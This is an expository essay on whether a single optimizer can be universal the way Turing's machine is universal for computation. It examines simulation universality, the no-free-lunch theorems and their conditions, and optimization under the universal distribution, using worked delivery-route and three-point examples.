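# Can There Be a Universal Optimizer, as There Are Universal Computers?

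## What makes a computer universal, and what could the word mean for an optimizer?

A universal computer can do the work of any other computer when given a description of it. The English mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that such a machine is possible, and every laptop and phone is now an example, except that its memory is limited. Optimization is the search for the best option among many, such as the shortest route, the cheapest design, or the timetable with the fewest clashes. Engineers and mathematicians have devised many methods for it, most suited to one kind of problem. If one machine is enough for all computation, perhaps one method is enough for all optimization. The answer depends on what "universal" means for a method, and it could mean several quite different things.

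### One machine that runs all the others

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a simple machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

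Turing also gave a standard way to write a table down. One of his machines prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, and needs four rules. In state 1, on a blank square, the first rule makes the machine print 0, move right and go to state 2. In Turing's code this rule becomes the string DADDCRDAA followed by a semicolon, where DA stands for state 1, D for a blank, DC for the symbol 0, R for a move to the right and DAA for state 2. Replacing each character with a digit turns the rule into 3133253117, and the four rules together into a 47-digit number. The table can be rebuilt exactly from that number. Since a tape can hold a number, one machine's tape can hold a complete description of another machine.

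The universal machine has a fixed table of rules, and its tape starts with the coded rules of some machine M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a tape with two regions, one for M's rules and the other for a growing record of M's successive situations (the contents of its tape, the position of its head, its state). The universal machine compares the latest situation with the rules until one matches, marks what that rule prescribes, writes out the next situation, and repeats. It does all this by finding, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters, and the procedure doesn't depend on what M is for.

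Arora and Barak (2007) recall in their textbook *Computational Complexity* that the idea of a universal machine was once counterintuitive. The universal machine has a fixed number of states and symbols, while the machine it imitates may have far more. It can still imitate that machine by encoding the states and symbols as strings, with a longer string for state 5,000 than for state 5. The imitation is only modestly slower. If M finishes within T steps, a well-built universal machine does the same job within C·T·log T steps, where C depends on M's symbols, tapes and states but not on the length of the input. For a job of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. A cruder construction, which is easier to prove correct, replaces T·log T with T², which is a trillion for the same job.

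Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. If it is right, no future device will compute anything that a universal machine cannot.

### Problems, budgets and optimizers

An optimization problem consists of a set of candidates, an objective function that gives each candidate a value to be maximized or minimized, and a budget of time or evaluations. Suppose a delivery van has to visit three customers on one straight road and return to its depot. Customer A is 1 km east of the depot, B is 2 km west, and C is 5 km east. The candidates are the six possible visiting orders, the objective function is the length of the round trip, and the budget might be the number of routes the dispatcher has time to measure.

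An optimizer is a procedure that takes such a problem and returns a candidate, aiming for the best value. Burgin and Eberbach point out in *Evolutionary Optimization in an Algorithmic Setting* that this definition also covers any goal that a candidate either meets or misses, because the optimizer can maximize a value that is 1 if the candidate meets the goal and 0 if it does not. Mathematicians also use the word "optimizer" for the best candidate itself, as *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) does. A universal optimizer in that sense would be a single answer to every problem, so here the word means the procedure.

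Two simple optimizers can plan the van's route. Exhaustive search measures all six orders and finds that the shortest trip is 14 km. The nearest-stop rule always sends the van to the closest customer it has not yet visited, so the van goes to A, doubles back to B, crosses the whole road to C and returns home, for a total of 16 km. Four of the six orders take 14 km and the other two take 16 km, so the rule picks one of the two longest.

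With twenty customers, the nearest-stop rule becomes the better choice. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so exhaustive search would take about 77 years on a computer that measured a billion of them every second. The nearest-stop rule checks only 210 distances, so the van can leave this morning, though its route may be poor. Burgin and Eberbach call a search method *optimal* if it finds the best value, *search optimal* if it finds a solution with the least use of resources, and *totally optimal* if it does both.

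### Universality by simulation

Exhaustive search and the nearest-stop rule are both programs, so a universal computer can run them, along with every other optimizer that anyone can write as a program. This is simulation universality, and it requires nothing beyond Turing's original construction. A universal machine can also enforce a budget. Arora and Barak describe a version with a step counter, which reports failure if the simulated program has not finished in the time allowed. The objective function can even be a physical measurement that no program can inspect, as long as the computer can send out a candidate and read back its value.

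Burgin and Eberbach define universality formally for evolutionary algorithms, a family of optimizers loosely modelled on natural selection. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, say fifty delivery routes. A variation operator v alters them, perhaps by swapping two stops, and a selection operator s keeps the better ones, so each generation is computed from the last by X[t+1] = s(v(X[t])). An evolutionary Turing machine is a series of Turing machines, each of which turns one generation into the next. The *universal* evolutionary Turing machine takes the code of any such series E and a starting population X[0]. It produces the same next population X[1] as E would, then uses the code and X[1] to produce X[2], and continues until E would stop. Eberbach had shown in 2005 that this machine exists. The construction is short because an ordinary universal Turing machine can read the code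 at every generation.

Burgin and Eberbach also hold that evolutionary machines can go beyond Turing machines. This claim is separate from the existence of a universal evolutionary machine, and it depends on allowing the series to be infinite. Eberbach (2024), in *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation*, proves that an infinite series of very simple automata can recognize any set of words. But the proof gives each word in the set its own automaton, so the series already contains the answers. The result therefore doesn't help a computer that has to generate the series from a finite program.

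The universal evolutionary machine finds exactly the routes that E finds, so its routes are only as good as E's. If a coding error makes E keep the longest routes instead of the shortest, the universal machine will produce long routes too. Somebody still has to choose E, and that is the difficult part. A dispatcher should use exhaustive search for three customers but not for twenty, and having a computer that can run either method doesn't help with choosing between them. Burgin and Eberbach themselves take it as known that no best evolutionary algorithm exists.

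People who want a universal optimizer usually want to avoid that choice. *A general optimization solver based on OP-to-MaxSAT reduction* describes a recent attempt to make it unnecessary.

 

That paper (2026) translates many types of problem into MaxSAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy as many of a list of conditions as possible. It then runs a program built for MaxSAT on the result. Its experiments cover 11 types of problem. Translation means the user doesn't have to pick a method for each type, but MaxSAT is itself a hard problem, and a program written for delivery routes may still find better routes sooner. *D-IMPL* (2026) uses the phrase "universal optimizer" more narrowly, for a trained method that handles one family of problems that differ only in their parameters.

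### Universality by performance

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) ask the more ambitious question of whether one general solver could tackle any unseen task nearly as efficiently as the best solver made for that task. This is performance universality, the ability to do as well as any other optimizer, exactly or up to a stated loss, on every problem of a stated kind. Whether an optimizer can have this ability depends on how much loss is allowed and which kind of problem is chosen.

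Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that any such notion can be both achievable and interesting. If the class of tasks is unrestricted, it includes questions that no program can answer. If it is narrow enough for one system to solve everything in it, the result depends entirely on the restriction, and "universal problem solver" is an inflated name for competence in a bounded domain. This is a good argument against requiring a system to *solve* everything. It has less force against a comparison, because an optimizer can match all its rivals on a problem that none of them can solve.

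Universality can also be made easier to achieve by weakening the comparison. For learning from data, *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) compares its learner only with learners that a program can carry out, and requires it to match each of them eventually, as the data grow. At any particular amount of data, some other learner may still be ahead. This guarantee is meaningful, but weaker than most people would expect from the word "universal".

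### Bits, constant factors and verifiers

The length of a program is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it. The Python program `print("01"*500000)` has 18 characters of eight bits each, so its length is 144 bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program above prints a million digits, so the complexity of that string is at most 144 bits. For nearly all records of a million coin tosses, however, the shortest program does little more than print a stored copy of the record. This is because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

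The figure depends on the programming language, but only within limits, again because of Turing's idea. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives a definition from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the subject, under which a machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by x, does what V does with x alone. The string v works as an interpreter, so moving from V's language to U's lengthens the shortest program for any object by at most the length of v.

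A constant factor is a multiplier on running time that stays the same as the problem grows. A method that always takes three times as long as another is slower by a constant factor of 3. A difference in growth rate matters more on large problems. Arora and Barak compare 100·n·log n steps with n² steps. The two are about equal at n = 1,000, but at n = 1,000,000 the first is about 500 times smaller, despite its factor of 100. Theorists therefore tend to ignore constant factors. People who run the algorithms cannot always do so, because even a factor of 2^100 counts as constant.

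A verifier is a program that quickly checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Achille and Soatto give two other examples: code that must pass a set of tests and a theorem that must satisfy a proof checker. With a verifier, blindly trying candidates one by one will eventually find an answer if one exists, and the only question is how long it takes. Optimization problems do not always come with a verifier. Adding up the distances shows at once whether a route for twenty customers is shorter than 100 km, but not whether it is the shortest route, and nobody knows a quick general check for that.

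### The stronger questions

With these terms, the hope for a universal optimizer divides into separate questions:

- Can one optimizer be the best on every problem, given the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all optimizers that can only evaluate the objective function at chosen points perform equally on a uniform average over all objective functions?
- Can one be the best on average if the average is not uniform, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes?
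- Can one be as fast as any rival up to a constant factor, which is the aim of Levin search, a way of running all programs in parallel until a verifier accepts an answer?
- Can one be the best within a limited class of problems, such as finding the lowest point of a smooth bowl?
- Can one come close to the best of a given set of rivals without knowing beforehand which of them that will be?
- Can one succeed in any environment, including those where its own actions change what it faces next?

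## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out a best optimizer?

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, on average over all possible objective functions, every black-box optimizer does exactly as well as choosing points at random. A black-box optimizer is one that can only evaluate the objective function at chosen points. For example, when the goal is to find the function's highest point, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, does no better on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst. Many researchers take this no-free-lunch theorem as proof that there is no best optimizer, but whether it is depends on what the theorem assumes and what "best" means.

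### The theorem

The theorem concerns a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible values. Both sets are finite for any optimizer that runs on a computer, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. There are |Y|^|X| possible objective functions f, where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of values. An optimizer, a, chooses a first candidate, learns its value, uses that value to choose a second candidate, and continues, never choosing the same one twice. After m evaluations it has a sequence of m values. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) writes this sequence as Y(f, m, a). A performance measure c turns the sequence into a score, such as its highest value.

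For any two optimizers a and b, any number of evaluations m, any measure c and any score k, the theorem states that

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

where both sums run over all functions f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not. Each side is therefore a count of the functions on which the optimizer scores exactly k. If hill climbing reaches a score of 90 within ten evaluations on a million functions, random search also reaches 90 on a million functions, though usually not the same ones. This is stronger than a tie on average, because the best scores, the worst scores and everything in between also match.

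### A proof by counting

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on m, but a direct count is enough. An optimizer that uses no random numbers obtains any given sequence of m values on exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions. Its first candidate is always the same, since it has no information yet, so f must assign that candidate the first value in the sequence. This value determines the second candidate, to which f must assign the second value, and so on. The sequence therefore fixes f at m candidates and leaves it free to take any of |Y| values at each of the other |X| − m.

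That number doesn't depend on the optimizer. Every optimizer therefore produces each sequence on the same number of functions, and if a score depends only on the sequence, each value of the score occurs equally often for all optimizers. The result extends to optimizers that use random numbers, because fixing those numbers in advance makes such an optimizer deterministic.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, relays Joseph Culberson's way of picturing this. Drawing a function uniformly from all functions is the same as rolling a fair die, with one face for each possible value, whenever the optimizer evaluates a new candidate. Earlier rolls carry no information about the next one, so it makes no difference which candidate the optimizer tries next. Hill climbing fails on this average because a high value at one point doesn't make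 a high value at a neighboring point any more likely.

### Three points, eight functions

Suppose three points are in a row, each with the value 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are 2³ = 8 functions that assign these values to the points. One optimizer checks the points from left to right. Another checks the middle point first, then goes right if it found a 1 and left if it found a 0, and checks the remaining point last.

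| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Left to right: results in order | Evaluations to first 1 | Middle first: results in order | Evaluations to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | – | 000 | – |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 001 | 3 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Both optimizers obtain each of the eight result sequences exactly once, though not always from the same function. To find a 1 in all seven functions that contain one, each optimizer needs 11 evaluations in total, or 11/7 ≈ 1.57 per function on average, and any other optimizer would need the same.

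Igel and Toussaint give a general formula for this waiting time. If n of the |X| candidates are acceptable, every optimizer needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one. For three points, that is 2 evaluations when there is a single 1, 4/3 when there are two, and 1 when there are three. If only one of the 2.4 × 10^18 routes for twenty customers is best, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10^18 evaluations, half as many as checking every route.

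The tie disappears if we drop four functions from the average and keep only the four whose values never decrease from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111). An optimizer that starts at the right-hand end finds a 1 at its first evaluation on all three functions that contain one. An optimizer that works from left to right takes 3, 2 and 1 evaluations on those functions, an average of 2.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) reports a similar check on four points, with all 16 functions and all 24 fixed search orders. The results on the full set agreed with the theorem. Sroka then built new test sets by adding and subtracting the original functions, and these produced stable rankings of the search orders. The way a benchmark is built can therefore be enough to favour some optimizers.

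### The exact conditions for a tie

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all optimizers tie on a class of functions, with every function counted equally, if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the class among the candidates gives a function that is also in the class. The class {001, 010, 100} is closed, but the class of non-decreasing functions is not, because shuffling 001 can give 010.

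On three points, the eight functions fall into four blocks, according to how many 1s they contain. Shuffling can turn a function into any other function in its block but never into one outside it, so a closed class consists of whole blocks. Igel and Toussaint showed that when some functions are more probable than others, all optimizers tie if and only if the functions within each block are equally probable, a condition known as *block-uniform*. Probabilities may still differ between blocks. For example, if there is a 60% chance of exactly one 1 and a 40% chance of exactly two, with equal probabilities inside each block, every optimizer needs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4/3 ≈ 1.73 evaluations on average to find a 1.

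To prove that no weaker condition is enough, Igel and Toussaint take two functions f and g in one block, with f more probable than g. Optimizer a checks the candidates in some fixed order. Optimizer b checks them in a shuffled order, chosen so that b obtains from g the same values that a obtains from f. An optimizer scores 1 if it obtains exactly that complete sequence of values, and 0 otherwise. The expected score of a is the probability of f, and the expected score of b is the probability of g, so a has the higher expected score.

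This score is contrived, which points to a limit of the result. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) notes that if a class is not closed under permutation, it follows only that some two optimizers differ on some performance measure. The difference may be small, and the measure may be one nobody cares about. Igel and Toussaint therefore speak of a possible "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

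### Are real problems closed under permutation?

Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* counts the closed classes. Three points with two values have four blocks, which can be combined into 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed classes, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty classes in total. With eight points there are nine blocks and 511 closed classes out of more than 10^77 classes, which by their formula is about 4 in every 10^75.

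McDermott is right that this count shows little, because it relies on treating the problems people face as a class drawn at random from all classes. Under such a draw, every particular class is equally improbable, including the class of all delivery problems. A better argument uses the fact that in most problems some candidates are neighbours and others aren't. Two routes, for example, may be neighbours if they differ by one swap. Igel and Toussaint point out that if no function in a class has its highest and lowest values at neighbouring candidates, the class cannot be closed, because some shuffle would put those values at neighbouring candidates.

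McDermott gives an example with delivery routes. On a certain map of six cities, the shortest round trip has length 6 and the longest has length 32. Swapping two adjacent cities in the shortest trip gives six neighbouring trips, each of length 8. Suppose the shortest and longest trips exchange values and all the others keep theirs, so the trip that was shortest now has length 32. Each of its six neighbours shares four of its six legs, and together they contain each of those legs four times. If no distance is negative, the neighbours' lengths must add up to at least 4 × 32 = 128, but they add up to 6 × 8 = 48. The shuffled function is therefore not a route problem, so the class of route problems is not closed under shuffling. McDermott shows the same for a basic form of MaxSAT.

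The average over *all* functions is even further from practice, because nearly all of them are noise. Storing a function that assigned an unrelated 64-bit value to every route for twenty customers would take nearly 20 billion gigabytes, whereas the lengths of real routes can all be calculated from 210 distances.

### What the theorem leaves open

Two search algorithms can perform equally well on average even though one sometimes loses to the other by a wide margin. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, compared several orders for searching three points, including A, which checks them in the order 1, 2, 3, and B, which checks them in the order 2, 3, 1. When the only target is at point 1, A needs one evaluation and B needs three. B never beats A by two evaluations, but it beats A by one on three functions, while A beats B by one on only one other function.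 Someone who wants to avoid large losses should prefer A, and someone who wants to win more often should prefer B. Wolpert and Macready call A's kind of advantage a head-to-head minimax distinction, and leave open how common such distinctions are.

But neither criterion identifies a best optimizer overall here. By number of wins, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. By largest winning margin, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

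The theorem also ignores resources other than evaluations. Wolpert and Macready exclude running time, so an optimizer that computes for a year before each evaluation ties with one that takes a millisecond. They count only distinct evaluations, although many real optimizers return to candidates they have already tried. An optimizer that checks point 1 over and over finds a 1 on only four of the seven functions, so it is worse than its rivals on the uniform average. Radcliffe and Surry observe that avoiding repeats takes extra computation, because the optimizer must compare each new candidate with a growing record of old ones. One optimizer can therefore beat another across all functions by handling repeats with less computation.

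The theorem also doesn't cover problems whose inner workings the optimizer can inspect. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that evaluates incomplete candidates. Suppose a dispatcher with twenty customers has a complete route of 115 km, and the first eight stops of another route already total 120 km. Branch and bound then discards all 479 million routes that begin with those eight stops, without measuring any of them. A black-box optimizer can't do this, because it receives only the lengths of complete routes. In the three-point example, an optimizer that could read the table of values would need one evaluation instead of 11/7. Much practical optimization allows this kind of inspection, since the user usually has a formula, a map or a program and not just a device that returns values.

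Mathematicians disagree about whether the no-free-lunch theorem holds for continuous problems, such as choosing an angle between 0° and 90°. Auger and Teytaud argued in 2007 that it does not. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, found that optimizers can still tie if the value at each point is independent of the value at every other point, however close. Mathematicians usually exclude such functions by requiring measurability, which means roughly that the set of points where a function exceeds a given level has a definite size. Alabert and colleagues proved that under this requirement and a mild condition on the spread of values, optimizers tie only if each function is essentially constant, which leaves nothing to optimize. Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, regards measurability as an artificial restriction and holds that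 without it the theorem is true on any domain.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about which functions to include. An engineer can ignore the dispute. A computer stores angles to finitely many digits, so the original theorem applies in principle. But in nearly any problem worth solving, similar angles give similar results, which is enough for some optimizers to do better than others on average.

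### From equal averages to "no general-purpose optimizer"

The theorem does rule out a general-purpose black-box optimizer over all functions on a finite set. *A No Free Lunch Result for Optimization and Its Implications* (Smith, 2009) calls an optimizer general-purpose if it never does worse than random guessing and does better on some problems. Such an optimizer would have a higher average than random guessing, but the theorem makes the averages equal. McDermott compares this to the physicists' proof that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The theorem corrected a belief, common before 1997, that a robust method such as a genetic algorithm might beat random search on every problem.

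Researchers have often concluded much more. Radcliffe and Surry wrote that trying to construct universal algorithms is futile. Ho and Pepyne, whom McDermott quotes, held that one strategy can outperform another only if it is specialized to the specific problem. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) cites the theorems to support the view that no universally superior optimizer exists, and calls the idea of a best optimizer across all possible problems meaningless.

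Ho and Pepyne's wording is too strong. McDermott's counterexample is the problem of finding the string of bits with the most 1s. A hill climber that flips one bit at a time beats random search on this problem, but hill climbing isn't specialized to it. Hill climbing works on the very large class of problems where neighbouring candidates tend to have similar values.

McDermott argues that such a class might include everything people want to optimize. Researchers have spent decades keeping the methods that work and dropping those that don't, so today's generic optimizers may already suit the problems that arise in practice. If so, a single optimizer could beat random search on routes, timetables and engineering designs, while doing worse than random search on functions that nobody will ever want to optimize. It could even be better than all its rivals on average over the problems people care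 about. McDermott adds that anyone who claimed to have such an optimizer would need extraordinary evidence. The argument removes an objection to a general-purpose optimizer but doesn't show that one exists.

The theorem also applies only within one fixed set of candidates. An optimizer that does well on routes for twenty customers need not do badly on timetables, or even on routes for thirty customers, because each of these problems has a different set of candidates.

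Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but reply that this structure justifies the choice of an optimizer only if somebody knows what the structure is and builds it into the optimizer. In support, they note that optimizers also tie when performance is averaged over all possible probability distributions instead of over all functions. But an even average over all distributions makes every function equally probable, which was the original assumption. Their point is sound advice for a user who wants a guarantee beforehand, but as McDermott says, an optimizer's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows.

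Others concede that real problems have structure but still treat the theorem as a sign that one method for all of them is unlikely. McDermott answers, correctly, that a theorem provides no evidence about cases outside its assumptions. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026), a comparison of optimizers for software engineering, cites the theorem to argue that an exhaustive comparison is pointless, and tests 20 optimizers from seven families. Limiting the comparison may be a sensible way to save effort, but the theorem doesn't justify it, because a full comparison would be bound to end in a tie only if the software-engineering problems formed a class closed under permutation. McDermott also cites a traffic simulation study that makes the opposite error, taking varying results across 42 experiments as proof of the theorem. The results don't prove it, because the theorem is compatible both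 with different winners on the 42 problems and with a single winner on all of them.

The theorem is more useful as a reason to ask why an optimizer works. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem's bounds. An optimizer that beats random search must be exploiting some regularity in its problems, and a good explanation of its success identifies that regularity.

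### Running two optimizers and keeping the better one

A user who doesn't know which optimizer suits a problem might run two for a while and continue with whichever is ahead. Wolpert and Macready proved a no-free-lunch result for this strategy too. For a fixed objective function, continuing with the leader is no better than continuing with the other optimizer, on average over all pairs of optimizers that could have produced the results so far.

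Smith extends the result to repeated trials, in which both optimizers run many times from new starting points, and then disputes its importance. If one optimizer were the worse of the two on at least half of all starting points, the probability that it would win 100 randomly chosen trials in a row would be below 1 in 10^30. Cryptographers routinely treat risks of that size as zero, and Smith argues that a user may rationally do the same and trust the winner. Such a winning streak is a good reason to trust the optimizer on further runs of the same problem, but it is evidence about a new problem only if that problem resembles the old one.

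### A best optimizer for each weighting

In one sense, a best optimizer always exists. With finitely many candidates and values, there are only finitely many optimizers that never repeat a candidate and use no random numbers. Given a probability for every function and a way of scoring the results, at least one of these optimizers must have the highest expected score, and random numbers cannot improve on it. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, explains how to find it in principle by treating each evaluation as a move in a game against chance and computing the best moves backwards from the last one, although this computation is intractable in practice. Under block-uniform probabilities, all optimizers tie. Under other probabilities, one can do better than the rest, and which one depends on which functions are more probable.

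## Can one optimizer be best on average if simple problems are more likely?

Nearly all the functions in a uniform average are noise, and so very unlike the functions people want to optimize. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, points out that in practice a program of perhaps tens of megabytes can usually compute the objective function. A more realistic average would therefore give more weight to functions that short programs can compute. Optimizers no longer tie under such an average, and one could be the best without specializing in any one kind of problem. But its advantage is limited, because a simple function can still be very hard to optimize.

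### Choosing a function by tossing a coin

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter argue in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that if all we know about an objective function is that some computer program produced it, it is more natural to treat all programs evenly than to treat all functions evenly. One way to do this is to write a program by tossing a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, and run it on a universal computer. The tosses produce any particular 20-bit program with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and any particular 50-bit program with probability 2^−50, about one in 10^15. If the program prints a value for every candidate and stops, those values are the objective function.

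Several programs may print the same function f, so the probability of f is the sum of theirs. The shortest has K(f) bits, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and it contributes 2^−K(f). The whole sum exceeds this by at most a constant factor, so the *universal distribution* has a simpler definition:

m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where c makes the probabilities of all functions add up to 1. A function loses half its probability for every extra bit in its shortest program. The program may consult a list of the candidates and possible values, so a function doesn't count as complex merely because it has many candidates. The computer must also use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, since otherwise it could not tell when the coin tosses should stop.

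### An advantage of one evaluation

Streeter proved that the no-free-lunch theorem fails under the universal distribution. All optimizers tie only if every function is exactly as probable as each of its shuffled versions. But a function with a k-bit program has a probability of at least 2^−k, so at most 2^k functions can be that probable. For example, if each candidate is a 32-byte number and its score is the remainder after division by 256, a program of a few dozen bytes can compute the function. The function has about 2^(9 × 10^77) shuffled versions, far too many for each to be as probable as the original. Streeter acknowledged that the result doesn't show that any optimizer beats random search, or that optimizers differ on a measure anyone would normally use.

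Everitt and colleagues proved two further theorems, which hold once the number of candidates |X| is large enough. The threshold depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. The first theorem is that at least two optimizers differ on some performance measure. The proof uses *needle-in-a-haystack* functions, which have the value 1 at a single candidate, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. A program of fixed length can put the needle at the first candidate on the list. For some other candidates, a program needs about log₂|X| bits just to give the needle's position. With enough candidates, a function with its needle at one of these positions is less probable than the function with its needle in first place, although each is a shuffled version of the other.

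The second theorem concerns a measure people do care about, the number of evaluations an optimizer needs to find the maximum. The proof constructs two optimizers that begin by checking every candidate except the first and a few whose positions have no short description. If every value so far is 0, one optimizer checks the first candidate and then one of the remaining few, while the other checks the same two in the opposite order. The first candidate is more likely to hold the maximum, so the optimizer that checks it sooner has the better average. This is a free lunch, but it saves only one evaluation at the end of a nearly complete search.

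### Simple functions that hide their maximum

Needles also explain why no optimizer can do much better as the number of candidates grows. With a million candidates, it takes about 20 bits to specify the needle's position, so each needle function has about a millionth of some fixed probability. There are a million of these functions, and although each one becomes less probable as candidates are added, together they always have at least a fixed share, s, of the total probability. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, every optimizer needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average for these functions, because the 0s it has found don't help it decide where to look next.

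Everitt and colleagues proved that under the universal distribution, every optimizer, including those that no computer could run, needs at least s(|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average over all functions. Since no optimizer needs more than |X| evaluations, even the best can beat random search by at most a constant factor. When the only values are 0 and 1, optimizers do worse on average under the universal distribution than under the uniform one. A uniformly chosen function has the value 1 at about half its candidates, so any optimizer finds a 1 after about two evaluations on average, however many candidates there are.

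Rare failures can dominate this kind of average. Suppose one problem in a million were a needle function, and an optimizer solved every other problem in ten evaluations. With 2.4 × 10^18 candidates, as in the delivery problem with twenty customers, its average would still be over a trillion evaluations. The optimizer would look much better if judged by how often it succeeded within a thousand evaluations, since it would do so on at least 999,999 problems in a million.

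Everitt and colleagues' other bound covers many more performance measures, but only optimizers that a computer can run. It requires only that scores are never negative and that a program can decide which of two results has the higher score. For each optimizer a, there is a constant c_a above zero such that the average score is at least c_a times the highest possible score, however many candidates there are. This means that every optimizer does well, even random search, if high scores are good, and that none can do very well if high scores are bad, as when the score is the number of evaluations needed. The proof uses a short program that simulates the optimizer on every function and prints one on which its score is highest. This function therefore has a description only slightly longer than the optimizer's code, so its probability never falls below a fixed level. The bound is weak for measures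 whose highest score stays the same as the search space grows, such as failure within a thousand evaluations.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that no computable optimizer can do much better than random search, but this holds only in the limit of very large search spaces. They estimate that c_a is of the order of 2^−100 for an optimizer with 100 bits of code. With twenty customers, the bound is then far below one evaluation, so it restricts nothing. With thirty customers, it is about 200 evaluations, out of 2.7 × 10^32 possible routes. A real optimizer has much more than 100 bits of code, so its constant is even smaller. The result leaves room for enormous differences between optimizers on any problem people could attempt, and Everitt and colleagues themselves warn against making too much of it.

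Some practical objectives are also too simple to have a needle at a patternless position. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, points out that a program can list all the candidates, evaluate each one and print the best. The shortest description of the best candidate is therefore at most slightly longer than the combined descriptions of the objective function and the set of candidates. If both are simple, the best candidate is simple too. For example, the string with the most 1s is the string of all 1s. A needle function can have its maximum at a patternless position only because the program that computes it contains that position.

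But many objectives contain a lot of arbitrary data. Dingle's own example is assigning n people to n jobs, which requires a table of n² scores. In the delivery problem, the 210 distances take up 2,100 bits at ten bits each, while 62 bits are enough to specify any route, so Dingle's bound doesn't rule out any route.

### Weights that no program can compute

Under the universal distribution, as under any other, some optimizer has the best expected score. But no program can identify it, because no program can compute K(f) for every function f. Confirming that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for f requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might yet print f. A computer that keeps trying programs may find shorter and shorter descriptions of f, but in general it cannot determine when it has found the shortest.

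The weights also depend on the reference machine. If one machine needs a 300-bit interpreter to imitate another, switching between them can change a function's probability by a factor of 2^300. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any particular sequence of data, we can choose two machines whose probabilities for it have any ratio we like. For example, suppose a machine prints the function with its needle at candidate 738,201 when given the one-bit program 1. If a program begins with 0, the machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine is still universal, but the best optimizer for it probably starts at candidate 738,201. Everitt and colleagues' theorems hold for every reference machine, so they don't determine which optimizer is best.

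For prediction, the standard replies to these two difficulties are that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can replace the exact weights. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that these replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation behaves like the exact weights in the long run. The reply about the choice of machine is even weaker for optimization, because the search space is finite and the optimizer may have little time to use what it has learned.

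### Why simplicity helps prediction more

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines the forecasts of all programs, giving more weight to shorter ones and adjusting the weights as data arrive. A common measure of a forecast's loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If a rival forecaster starts with a weight of 2^−100, the combined forecast loses at most 100 bits more than that rival in total, however long the sequence is. Optimization has no such guarantee, because the small share of needle functions contributes a loss that grows with the number of candidates.

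Still, no computer can run the exact method. Sterkenburg presents the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, another program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor rated no more likely than the alternative. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

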